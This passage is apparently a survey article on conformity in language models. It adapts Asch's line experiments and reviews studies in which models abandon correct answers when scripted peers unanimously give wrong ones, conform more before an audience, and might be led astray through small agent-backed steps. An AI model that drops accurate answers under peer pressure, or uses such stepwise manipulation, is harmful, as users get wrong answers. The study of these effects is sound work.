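# Conformity and deference among language-model instances in group deliberation

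## Asch's experiments and how they are rebuilt for language models

A large language model is a program trained to continue text, and one trained model can run many conversations at once. Each running conversation or process is an instance, and two instances of the same model are copies of each other. Developers sometimes have several instances work on one problem by debating, voting or checking each other's output. Such arrangements help only if an instance with the right answer tends to keep it when the others disagree. Conformity means moving one's answer towards the answer peers give, where a peer is any other participant whose answer the tested model sees. Deference is narrower and means giving way to one particular source because of its confidence, rank or role.

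Experiments on conformity in language models take their design from social psychology, especially from a series of experiments that Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, published in the 1950s. Researchers often compare their results with his finding that people go along with the group about a third of the time. That figure is accurate, but it applies to one kind of trial, on a question that people almost never get wrong by themselves, and both conditions matter when testing a model.

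### The line experiment

Asch gathered seven to nine male college students in a classroom for what he called a test of visual judgement. One card showed a single vertical line. A second card showed three lines, numbered 1 to 3, one of which was the same length as the line on the first card. The students called out the number of the matching line in the order they sat. All but one were confederates who had met the experimenter beforehand. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer before his turn.

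*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes a session of 18 rounds. In the first two, the confederates answered correctly. In the third, the standard was 3 inches long, and every confederate matched it with a line of 3¾ inches. In all, they gave a unanimous wrong answer on 12 rounds, the critical trials, with errors of ¾ inch to 1¾ inches. They answered the other six correctly to stay credible. Asch told the confederates to speak firmly but not to argue with the subject, look straight at him or act surprised at his answers. The experimenter wrote everything down without comment and interviewed the subject afterwards.

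Another 37 students judged the lines without hearing anyone else. Thirty-five of them made no mistakes on the critical comparisons, and the group's error rate was 0.7%. The error rate was 36.8% among the 123 students who faced a majority.

Individuals varied widely around that average. Of the 123 participants, 29 never gave a wrong answer on a critical trial and six gave one on all twelve; the median was three wrong answers. Error rates also varied by trial, from 17% on the first critical trial to 54.5% on the fourth. Three separate groups of students showed a similar pattern across trials, so the error rate depended on the particular lines as well as on the person.

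On critical trials, 63.2% of the answers were correct, although subjects gave them aloud just after the group had given a different answer. Asch wrote that the majority was not the strongest force at work. The usual misreading is that most people, or most answers, went with the group, and textbooks have tended to leave out the evidence against it. The British Psychological Society describes a review of 20 textbooks by the psychologist Richard Griggs. Fourteen gave the share of responses that followed the crowd, and one gave the larger share that did not. Sixteen mentioned that about 75% of subjects yielded at least once, but none mentioned that 95% defied the majority at least once.

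Asch then varied the size of the majority. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), an article for general readers, he reported that a single opponent hardly changed anyone's answers, while two opponents produced errors on 13.6% of trials and three on 31.8%. He found little further increase with larger majorities of up to fifteen.

Unanimity mattered more than the size of the majority. When one peer, an ally, broke the unanimity by giving the correct answer, subjects erred only a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous majority. That would be about 9% if the starting point is 36.8%, though summaries of Asch's work often give about 5%. Errors also fell to 9% when the dissenter picked a line even further off than the majority's. Of 27 subjects who began with an ally, 18 were completely independent as long as he agreed with them, but once he joined the majority, their errors rose to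 about the level of people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when he left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

### Later replications

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments that used Asch's line task in 17 countries. On average, people followed the wrong majority on 29% of critical trials, with individual experiments ranging from 0% to 60%. The strict replications, which used Asch's lines and had confederates in the room, averaged 25%, lower than Asch's 36.8%. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries where people put more weight on the group relative to the individual. Bond and Smith could not confirm that the effect levels off once the majority reaches three people, since a straight line fitted the American data on majority size about as well as two curves from earlier theories.

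In a more recent test, *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023), students at the University of Bern each sat in a room with five confederates. Among the 202 students analysed, those who were not paid for correct answers erred on 33% of critical trials, while those who received one Swiss franc per correct answer erred on 25%. Payment therefore reduced conformity without removing it, though a franc is a small sum. The same students also answered five political questions after hearing the confederates, and the share saying yes differed by an average of 38 percentage points depending on what the confederates had said. Some of the line comparisons were deliberately hard, and the study had no group judging alone, so it is difficult to say how many of the errors students would have made anyway.

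A reasonable summary is that students judging lines in a group conform on a quarter to a third of critical trials. But rates range from 0% to 60% across experiments, so a model can look more or less conformist than people depending on which experiment it is compared with.

### Two reasons to go along

Some of Asch's participants called a 3¾-inch line equal to a 3-inch one. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, separated two reasons for such answers that Asch's set-up had mixed. Informational influence is following others because one takes their answers as evidence about the truth. Normative influence is following others to meet their expectations, in practice to fit in or avoid disapproval.

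The informational reason to conform is stronger than it looks. Deutsch and Gerard pointed out that a subject with his eyes shut could sensibly stake his life on a unanimous report from several people who can see the lines. With his eyes open, his own sight contradicts the group's report, and he normally trusts both completely.

To separate the two influences, they rebuilt the experiment with 101 students, each placed with three apparent peers. Each student completed one series with the lines in view and one from memory, for a total of 24 critical trials. In the face-to-face version, students made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the majority. In an anonymous version, they sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. The average fell to 5.92 errors, or about 25% of critical trials. Another version kept the partitions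 and buttons but offered theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, so a student's errors could hurt the group's chances of winning. The average rose to 12.47 errors, or over half of critical trials.

Judging by these numbers, fitting in clearly matters. But the anonymous students still made far more errors than people judging alone, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed the excess to informational influence. They compared it to being contradicted by a measuring instrument that one believes to be infallible, where there is nobody to please. The experiment didn't fully separate the two influences, because some students didn't understand that their answers were anonymous.

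In another variation, which bears directly on the experiments with models, some students wrote down their own answer before they saw anyone else's. Errors in the anonymous version dropped from 5.92 to 1.37 when students wrote on a sheet of paper, but only to 3.90 when they wrote on an erasable pad that nobody else would see.

Normative and informational influence differ in why people go along with a group. Whether they believe what they then say is a separate question. People who show public compliance say what the group says but privately keep their own view, while those who show private acceptance come to share the group's view. *Influencing and Conforming*, a chapter in a BCcampus open textbook, ties private acceptance to informational influence, which makes sense because people who treat others' answers as evidence should change their minds in response.

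In Asch's interviews, some subjects who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Some suspected that the majority were sheep following the first speaker but went along anyway, and others yielded to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results. Some subjects came to believe that the majority was right but kept dissenting because they felt obliged to report what they saw. An answer is therefore poor evidence of belief, whether or not it agrees with the majority.

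The standard way to separate compliance from acceptance is to have some people answer in private and measure how much conformity remains. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* identifies two problems with this method. The public and private answers usually come from different people, which makes the comparison noisy, and the oddness of answering privately while everyone else speaks aloud may itself affect the subject. Bond and Smith found no significant difference between experiments in which the majority learned the subject's answer and experiments in which it did not, although only 14 of their 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority.

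### From a classroom to a prompt

In the version for language models, the model reads the group's answers in its prompt (the text it receives) instead of hearing them in a room. The researcher starts with questions that have known answers, such as "Which planet has the shortest day: Jupiter, Saturn, Earth or Mars?" The model first answers alone, in this case correctly, with "Jupiter". The researcher then repeats the question in a second prompt, adds that five other participants each answered "Saturn", asks for a final answer, and compares it with the first. In the simplest form, the five are scripted peers, whose answers the experimenters wrote, as Asch wrote his confederates' lines. In a live debate, the peers are real instances that generate their own answers.

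Small choices in this design can change the result:

- The first answer may stay in view when the peers' answers arrive, or the second prompt may open a fresh conversation that contains no trace of it. Deutsch and Gerard's written answers are a reason to suspect that the two will give different rates, though whether a model behaves like a student with a sheet of paper is something to test.
- The model may have to answer at once, or it may first write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought.
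- A model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and merely asking again can prompt a change. A sound experiment therefore repeats the question without any peers, which does the job of Asch's 37 students judging alone.

Much of Asch's situation is missing when the experiment is rebuilt for language models. There is no room, no row of faces, no acquaintance whom the subject will meet again, and nothing that obviously corresponds to embarrassment. The instance has no lasting reputation to protect, because the next conversation normally starts from nothing. The closest human comparison is probably Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous panel of lights, though even there the students believed that the others were present. Bond and Smith deliberately left out studies in which people only read the answers of others who had done the task earlier, so their averages of 25% and 29%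 exclude the human experiments that most resemble a prompt.

Language models may be subject to normative influence as well as informational influence. They learn from text written by people, who often give way to each other, and developers then train them further on judgements of which replies people prefer. This training could produce a habit of agreeing that doesn't depend on embarrassment. Researchers can try to distinguish the two kinds of influence by varying the prompt. A rise in conformity when the prompt describes the peers as more accurate suggests informational influence, while a rise when the prompt adds only that the peers will read the answer suggests normative influence.

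Asch's questions were easy, and losing that feature may matter most when the experiments are rebuilt for language models. His subjects could see the lines, but a model's own answer to a hard question may well be wrong, and then moving towards its peers can be the right thing to do. Suppose a question has two options, and the model and each of three peers are right 70% of the time, independently of one another. If all three peers contradict the model, the odds that its own answer is correct are (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7)³, about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of about 16%, so it should switch. But if the three peers are copies that always make the same mistakes as each other, their agreement is no more evidence than a single peer's answer, and the probability is 50%. Mistakes that several instances tend to make on the same questions are called correlated errors, and they make a unanimous majority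 weaker evidence that its answer is correct.

Conformity to peers also differs from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person or agent addressing it at the cost of accuracy. A sycophantic model tells a user who thinks the answer is Saturn that Saturn is right. In the Asch design, the person asking wants the correct answer, and the pressure comes from third parties. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because the peers' answers often arrive inside the user's message and the model may treat them as a hint about what the user wants to hear. Asch's subjects who didn't want to spoil his results had a similar motive. One way to separate the two effects is to present the same wrong answer twice, once as the user's opinion and once as the peers'.

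### Three measures on one set of questions

Studies of models report conformity as a percentage, but they calculate it in at least three ways. An invented example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions alone and gets 80 right. The experimenters then script its peers to give a unanimous wrong answer on 50 of the questions and the correct answer on the other 50.

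| Peers' answer | Questions | Right alone | Right after seeing peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 40 | 28 |
| Correct | 50 | 40 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 74 |

The share of answers adopting the peers' wrong choice is calculated from only the 50 questions in the first row. Suppose the model switched to the peers' choice from the correct answer on 12 questions and from a different wrong answer on two, and had already picked it alone on four. Then 18 of its 50 final answers, or 36%, match the peers' choice. It had picked that choice alone on four of the 50, or 8%, so the increase is 28 percentage points.

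Revision rates measure how often a model changes its answer for better or worse after seeing others' answers. A harmful revision changes a correct answer to a wrong one, and a beneficial revision changes a wrong answer to the correct one. Here, the model made 12 harmful revisions on the 40 questions where it was right and its peers were wrong, a rate of 30%. It made 6 beneficial revisions on the 10 questions where it was wrong and its peers were right, a rate of 60%. The beneficial rate is twice the harmful rate, yet the model ends up with six fewer correct answers because the harmful rate applies to 40 questions and the beneficial rate to only 10. Researchers can also choose a different denominator. If they divide the same 12 harmful revisions by all 80 initially correct answers, they will report a harmful rate of 15%.

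The shift in an answer distribution captures movement that the other two measures miss. To measure it, the researcher runs a question many times or reads off the probability that the model assigns to each option. Suppose the correct option A starts at 70%, B at 20%, C at 6% and D at 4%, and that after the peers choose B, these become 52%, 40%, 5% and 3%. The total shift, commonly stated as half the sum of the absolute changes, is 20 percentage points. B's share has doubled, but A is still the most likely answer, so a study that records only the top answer would find no conformity. If A instead led B by 51% to 49%, a shift of two points toward B would change the top answer.

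Asch's 36.8% comes closest to the first measure. People judging lines alone are almost never wrong, so for his subjects this figure was nearly the same as a harmful revision rate, and beneficial revisions were almost impossible. On harder questions the measures diverge, and the same behaviour in a model can produce a 36% adoption share, a 30% harmful revision rate and a 20-point shift.

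## Six frontier models and an invented consensus

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) rebuilds Asch's experiment around single questions. The design works because a language model starts a fresh conversation with no memory of the last one. Asking one person the same question a hundred times reveals little, because people remember what they have just answered. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou ran the experiment in October 2026 on six recent models: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google.

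Most earlier studies ask a model many different questions and count how often it switches to its peers' answer. Asking one question a hundred times instead lets researchers estimate the model's answer distribution, which the companies behind these models don't let outsiders read directly.

### One question, a hundred times

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou wanted a task as easy for a language model as matching lines is for a student. They chose filling in a missing word, which is close to what models learn to do in training, and used ten sentences in the style of the American SAT. In one, Anna has studied for weeks but can't shake a certain feeling when she sees trigonometry problems on her midterm, and the model has to name the feeling.

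The tested model first fills the blank 100 times without seeing any options. Words that appear in at least 5% of the replies count as words it already uses. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then suggests words that the tested model never wrote, at three distances in meaning from its most frequent word. A near word leaves the meaning of the sentence much the same, a medium word keeps part of it, and a far word changes or reverses it. Claude Opus 5.5 most often wrote "dread" in Anna's sentence and sometimes wrote "anxiety". GPT-5.6 Terra suggested "apprehension" as the near word, "unease" as the medium word and "excitement" as the far word.

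The test is a multiple-choice question with a pair of these words and two far words as fillers. The model answers it 100 times alone, then 100 times each with one, two, five and ten other participants. These participants are scripted, and they all choose the distractor, the word of the pair that the model picked less often alone. Every trial is a new chat, so the model has no access to its earlier answers.

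The conformity shift is how much more often, in percentage points, a model chooses the distractor with peers present than alone. When offered "dread" and the distractor "anxiety", Opus 5.5 picked "anxiety" 1% of the time alone, 9% after one peer, 46% after two, 52% after five and 63% after ten, a conformity shift of 62 points with ten peers. Models chose a filler in only 583 of the experiment's 197,976 trials, so nearly all the shifts were between the two words in each pair.

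With 100 answers on each side, the frequency of a word that the model picks half the time can easily differ by ten points by chance, so the researchers tested each shift for statistical significance. Their way of choosing the distractor still leaves a small bias. If a model really picks two words equally often, the one that happens to come up less in 100 trials will average about 46%, and its return to 50% in the next 100 will look like a four-point shift, which is small compared with most of the shifts they found.

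### How far the models moved

| Pair of words offered | Questions | Mean shift with ten peers (points) | Questions with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent word and another the model already uses | 36 | 49 | 31 |
| Most frequent word and near word | 60 | 30 | 38 |
| Most frequent word and medium word | 60 | 24 | 28 |
| Most frequent word and far word | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Near word and medium word | 60 | 43 | 47 |
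| Near word and far word | 60 | below 1 | 0 |
| Medium word and far word | 60 | below 1 | 3 |

A single peer produced a mean shift of 22 points between words the model already used. With ten peers, the mean for these pairs ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also moved furthest towards near and medium words. Some models' averages rest on very few questions, because a question yields such a pair only if the model gave several different words across its open answers. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had eight pairs each. The average for Gemini 4 Argon means little because it had only two pairs, with shifts of 0 and 85 points.

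Occasionally, a model moved away from its peers' choice. In one test, models chose either "empty" or "deserted" to complete a sentence about a gallery that was almost ___ on a Saturday afternoon. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose "deserted" 43% of the time alone, but only 2% after five or ten peers had all chosen it. Given the same pair of words, GPT-6 Luna moved 37 percentage points towards "deserted". It is hard to see how a general rule about social pressure could explain both results.

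The experiment's main limit is that several words fit each blank. "Dread" and "anxiety" are both good answers, and a near word is by construction almost a synonym of the model's preferred word. Switching between them doesn't make the answer worse, so a shift of 49 points doesn't mean that the model abandoned correct answers for wrong ones 49% of the time. Without an answer key, we can't calculate how often revisions were harmful, and comparing these shifts with Asch's 36.8% would be a mistake.

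The questions most like Asch's are the ones with far words, which usually make the sentence wrong. For example, "full" doesn't fit a sentence saying that an exhibition was almost ___ "even though" it was advertised and entry was free. The models' answers hardly changed on these questions. This is reassuring, but near zero, a large increase in the odds can amount to a tiny fraction of a percentage point. The rise from 1% to 63% for "anxiety" multiplied its odds by about 170. If Opus 5.5 starts with a one-in-a-million chance of choosing "excitement", the same increase would bring it to about one in 6,000, and 100 trials would almost certainly still show none. So the models may give no weight to an absurd consensus, or they may give it the usual weight but start out much more strongly against the answer.

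Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could exploit the difference between close and distant words by leading a model through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents. They did not test this, since each of their trials has only one step. A model that accepts "unease" for "dread" might still stop well before "excitement".

### Earlier tests with an answer key

To see models abandon correct answers to a unanimous group, one has to turn to earlier tests, mostly on models that are now well behind the frontier. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a benchmark called BenchForm from 3,299 multiple-choice questions that call for reasoning or careful reading. They ran it on 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, under five protocols:

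- Raw: the model answers alone.
- Correct Guidance: six scripted peers give the correct answer first.
- Wrong Guidance: the six peers all give the same wrong answer first.
- Trust: the prompt first shows earlier discussions in which the peers answered other questions correctly. On the current question, they all give a wrong answer.
- Doubt: the peers answered wrongly in the earlier discussions and give the correct answer now.

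The prompt doesn't mark the earlier answers as right or wrong, so the model has to judge its peers' record for itself. For each of the three protocols meant to mislead, the table gives the percentage of questions that the largest model in each series answered correctly alone but got wrong under the protocol.

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
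| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Average | 23.5 | 31.3 | 47.2 |

Weng and colleagues call all of these conformity rates, but only the first two columns measure conformity. Under Doubt, the peers answer the final question correctly, so a model that gets it wrong has moved away from them. The high figures in that column measure distrust, some of it reasonable, since the peers were wrong every time before.

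The other two columns do show models following a wrong group, and four of the five did so more often when the group had a good record. Small models were far more pliable. Under Wrong Guidance, Qwen2 7B dropped 95.3% of its correct answers, against 28.9% for the 72B version. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

These rates probably include some errors that have nothing to do with peers. Weng and colleagues did not subtract the answers that change when a model gets the same question again, and a long prompt full of old discussions could cause mistakes by itself. They also asked models to double-check their answers. Under Trust, this cut Llama 3 70B's rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2 72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%, because Qwen2 72B tended to side with the majority when rechecking.

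### Majority size and dissent

For the six models of 2026, the mean shift grew as the number of peers rose from one to five, then changed by less than three points between five and ten. Conformity among Asch's subjects similarly levelled off at about three peers. But GPT-6 Sol moved less with ten peers than with five in all four types of question that produced a sizeable shift. When it chose between "composed" and "collected", its shift was 60 points with five peers and only 10 with ten. It may have moved less because ten identical answers look contrived, but the experiment can't confirm that.

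Smaller models are less likely to level off as peers are added. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, showed pictures to 12 open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters and asked, for example, which of two coloured squares matched a reference square. They kept only pictures that a model got right with certainty when alone, then measured the probability it gave to the wrong answer as peers were added. For most models this probability was still rising at ten peers, and in some cases it had almost reached 1. A few of the larger models levelled off at three or four peers.

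Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, also found that conformity grew with the size of the majority. They tested open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with up to nine peers. In a control condition, each peer gave a wrong answer picked at random, and adding more of these peers did little harm to Llama 3 8B's accuracy. The loss of accuracy with larger majorities therefore came from the peers' agreement rather than from a longer prompt or the wrong answers in it.

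Models conform less when their peers disagree with one another, as Asch's subjects did. In the colour task, Bellina and colleagues found that making 20% of the peers' answers correct reduced conformity markedly, and an even split removed nearly all of it. Even a wrong dissenter can reduce conformity. When Zhu and colleagues added one peer with a different wrong answer, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, the two more conformist of their four models, kept their correct answers more often.

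BenchForm appears to contradict this. With one dissenter among the six peers, Qwen2 72B's error rate under Trust rose from about 30% to 39.9%, and Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter may make conformity worse. But their dissenter, unlike Asch's ally, had a record of wrong answers. They took a peer who now gave the correct answer and rewrote the earlier discussions so that this peer had been wrong in all of them. The model saw five peers with a good record opposed by one with a bad record, and it sided with the five.

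In BenchForm, the size of the majority also mattered more than the length of the shared history. Under Doubt, cutting the bloc of agreeing peers from six to three lowered Llama 3 70B's error rate from 69.9% to 32.6%. Cutting the history from five discussions to one lowered it only to about 62%.

### The model's own uncertainty

A model that treats peers as evidence should conform more when it is less confident. Zhu and colleagues tested this on questions the models had answered correctly alone, measuring confidence as the probability a model gave to its own answer. All four models had been more confident on questions where they never followed the majority than on those where they followed it at least once. Llama 3 8B also tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge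 exam for models.

A medical experiment seems to support this. Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues, in *A controlled trial examining large language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* (2025), gave GPT-4o three tasks ranked by diagnostic uncertainty: comparing circles, identifying brain tumours, and making psychiatric assessments from children's drawings. Alone, GPT-4o was right every time. After five wrong answers from peers, its accuracy fell to 50% on the circles, 40% on the tumours and 0% on the drawings. When the peers gave a mixture of right and wrong answers, its accuracy was 80%, 100% and 0%, respectively.

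Each of those percentages comes from ten trials, so the difference between 50% and 40% is one correct answer, which is too small to mean anything. The drop on the drawings is too large to dismiss that way. But the tasks differ in much more than uncertainty, and GPT-4o's perfect score when answering alone gives no sign that it was less sure about the drawings than about the circles. The researchers ranked the tasks by how uncertain the diagnosis is for the profession, which may differ from how uncertain the model was.

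Bellina and colleagues tried to separate the effects of task difficulty and model confidence on conformity. They made the colour task harder by bringing the two colours closer together, and conformity rose with difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.97 for Qwen2.5 32B). When they put difficulty and confidence into one regression across all the models, only difficulty predicted conformity. They concluded that making a model more confident doesn't necessarily protect it from conforming.

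The apparent conflict with Zhu and colleagues rests on a doubtful measure of confidence. Bellina and colleagues used the raw score that a model assigns to the correct answer before it converts its scores into probabilities. The probability depends on the gap between the two answers' scores, so a high score for one of them is weak evidence of confidence by itself. They had also discarded every picture on which the model wasn't already certain, which left little variation in confidence to detect. Harder pictures may well have narrowed the gap between the scores, in which case the difficulty measure captured some of the uncertainty that the confidence measure missed.

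The fill-in-the-blank results also suggest that conformity is linked to uncertainty. Within the same sentence, the six models moved 14 to 19 points further towards a word they already used than towards a near word they had never written. A model that divides its open answers between two words is undecided, and a few peers can determine which one it chooses.

### Evidence or fitting in

Zhu and colleagues interpret conformity as outside information outweighing what a model learned in training. On this reading, models treat their peers only as evidence. That would explain why uncertain models conform more, and why, in BenchForm, a group with a good record usually misled models more often than a group with no record.

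Repetition is a simpler explanation for part of the effect. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B drew most heavily on the repeated answer letters in the prompt. When they replaced the list of answers with a single sentence saying that all previous participants had chosen B, conformity fell substantially, although the evidence was the same. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou listed every peer's answer on its own line and had no condition that repeated the distractor without attributing it to anyone, so repetition may also explain some of the shift they found.

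Neither explanation predicts that a model's answer will depend on who sees it. Bellina and colleagues told models that the other participants either would or would not see their reply, using 100 wordings of each message. Most models conformed more when told their reply would be seen, while a few showed no difference or conformed slightly less.

They also tested Social Impact Theory, under which conformity among people depends on how many people exert influence, their strength (such as authority or expertise) and their immediacy (how close they are socially or in space and time). Describing the peers as figures such as scientists or judges raised conformity by about 15% on average. Describing them as far away, or their answers as given long ago, lowered it by up to about 30%. These effects match the directions the theory predicts, but the theory as they state it gives no formula for combining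 the three factors, so a wide range of results would have fitted. The effect of distance is the hardest to explain if the models treat peers' answers as evidence, because a participant in another place can judge the same picture just as well.

The most direct evidence for normative influence comes from *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026), which uses a question with no correct answer. The model takes part in a meeting of 20 that will vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The researchers give the model a private preference, say for the apple, and tell it that the few people it asked beforehand all prefer the banana. They repeated each prompt 120 times and averaged the results over both directions, so that any general bias toward one fruit would cancel out.

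Bito and colleagues then changed one detail at a time. With four peers, all the models except GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B sided with their peers more often when the ballot carried the model's name than when it was anonymous. Adding that the vote would count in a later performance evaluation raised conformity in five of the six models, including GPT-5.1, which reacted strongly. Telling the model that it would keep working with the same people raised conformity in four, and a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, was already at 100%. For comparison, the researchers also told the models that their peers had seen the room and checked the wall colour and lighting, which raised conformity in five models too. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of the changes.

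A named ballot gives the model no new information about fruit, so the claim that models treat peers only as evidence can't explain these results. Together with the public and private replies in the picture tasks, the results are good evidence that many models conform more when a prompt mentions an audience. They are much weaker evidence that a model wants approval, because a habit of agreeing learned in training would produce the same answers, and so would reading the sentence about evaluation as a hint from the prompt's writer.

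The task also makes conformity easy. The preference for apples comes from the prompt, so the model doesn't have to abandon a view of its own, and agreeing with the others about a fruit bowl is ordinary courtesy. A model that does so might still refuse to call a false statement true. The picture tasks provide stronger evidence on this point because they have correct answers, although the models tested there were small.

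Bito and colleagues also compared how the activations of Llama 3.1 70B changed when they made the ballot public and when they gave the peers extra knowledge. They suggest that distinct mechanisms may drive the two kinds of conformity. But the prompts in the two comparisons contain different sentences, which would produce different activation changes even if the mechanism were the same. A more convincing test would show that altering one of these activation patterns changes how much the model conforms to an audience without changing its response to better-informed peers.

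Asking the models for their reasons doesn't settle the question either. Weng and colleagues asked two models about cases in which the peers' answers had changed theirs. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B did so in 7 of 260.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou apply the same two terms to their word pairs. They call movement towards a word the model already uses "informational" and movement towards a word it never wrote "closer to normative", though they deny that a model feels social pressure. The second label is hard to justify, since a model can learn from its peers that "apprehension" fits a sentence just as it can learn that "anxiety" does. Their prompts never mention who will see the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the six newest models would conform more in front of an audience.

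## Whether wrong majorities mislead more than right ones correct

Language models often give up a correct answer when their peers unanimously give a wrong one. This deference can also help a model, since peers who are right can correct its mistakes. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured both effects in one experiment and concluded that agreement on a wrong answer misleads models much more than agreement on a right answer corrects them. Their data support a narrower claim, and other experiments, mostly on larger models, found the opposite.

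### Three panels of six peers

Qu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. Four of the datasets contain reasoning puzzles, such as working out who holds which object after a series of swaps, and the other three mainly test knowledge. Each model first answered alone. Its answer stayed in the conversation, and the next message showed six named, scripted peers, each briefly stating a choice without giving reasons. The model then answered again.

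The peers form one of three panels:

- Mixed: three peers give the correct answer, and the other three each give a different wrong answer.
- All-correct: all six give the correct answer.
- All-wrong: all six give the same wrong answer, picked at random.

The models changed 15.6% of their correct answers to wrong ones with a mixed panel and 62.9% with an all-wrong panel, a rise of 47.3 points. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers with a mixed panel and 51.5% with an all-correct panel, a rise of only 18.8 points.

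Qu and colleagues also compared the odds of revision (the probability of a revision divided by the probability of no revision). After adjusting for the model, dataset and question, they found that an all-wrong panel multiplied the odds of a harmful revision by 28.5, while an all-correct panel multiplied the odds of a beneficial one by 5.2. The unadjusted percentages give smaller ratios, about 9 and 2.

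These averages combine very different models:

| Model | Harmful, mixed (%) | Harmful, all-wrong (%) | Beneficial, mixed (%) | Beneficial, all-correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| All four | 15.6 | 62.9 | 32.7 | 51.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B accepted almost anything that six peers agreed on. Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answers, and even six correct peers fixed only one in twenty of its mistakes. Mistral-7B is an exception to the finding that wrong majorities mislead more than right ones correct, because its beneficial revisions rose by 15.5 points and its harmful ones by only 9.6.

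### Where the asymmetry comes from

Part of the asymmetry comes from using the mixed panel as the baseline. In that panel, the correct answer has three votes and each wrong answer has one, so the correct answer leads by two. An all-correct panel extends that lead to six votes, a change of four, while an all-wrong panel turns it into a six-vote deficit, a change of eight. The mixed panel also corrects some mistakes, which leaves fewer for the all-correct panel to correct.

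The gap between harmful and beneficial revisions is larger when measured from the mixed baseline than when final rates are compared. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers when the panel was wrong and fixed 98.2% of its mistakes when the panel was right, so it was about equally easy to move in either direction. Measured from the mixed baseline, however, its harmful revisions rose by 91 points and its beneficial revisions by 43. Across all four models, harmful revisions rose by 28.5 points more than beneficial ones, but the final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, differ by only 11.4 points.

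Qu and colleagues never repeated the question without peers. The closest condition was a panel in which all six peers said they were unsure. The models still changed 25.3% of their answers overall, ranging from 7.4% for Qwen2.5-7B to about 44% for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the revision by those two models may therefore have little to do with what the peers answered. They report only how often answers changed in this panel, not how many of the changes were harmful.

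They also suggest that peers corrected fewer answers because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder. But a model can copy a letter from six peers without solving the question, and models usually conform more when they are less certain. Across panels with and without a peer in a senior role, the four models abandoned 72.6% of their wrong answers when all the peers were right, compared with 63.9% of their correct answers when all the peers were wrong. However, 19.9% of the wrong answers changed to another wrong option, which no peer had chosen.

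The fairest comparison uses only the questions that the models first got wrong, since it needs no baseline and keeps the difficulty the same. On these questions, the models switched to the panel's choice 56.8% of the time when it was wrong and 52.7% of the time when it was correct. The first figure probably understates how often wrong panels sway the models, because a wrong answer picked at random will sometimes be the one the model already held, so it can't switch. On these questions, then, the models were at least as ready to accept a wrong answer as the right one.

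Peers might correct more mistakes when they explain their answers. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested this with Qwen3.5-27B on questions it gets right only some of the time. The model saw its earlier reasoning and answer, followed by a note from another participant. A note naming the correct option fixed 23.3% of its wrong answers, and adding a true explanation raised this to 71.4%. A note naming a wrong option overturned 1.9% of its correct answers, and adding a persuasive false explanation raised this to 20.5%. Explanations thus added 48 points to the correction rate but only 19 to the rate of overturned correct answers. Qu and colleagues' experiment left out explanations, so it may have understated how much peers help, though Ni tested only one model with a single adviser.

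Two more experiments compare the two directions without a mixed panel. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters with four scripted peers that all gave the same answer. The questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam; GPQA, a set of very hard science questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options.

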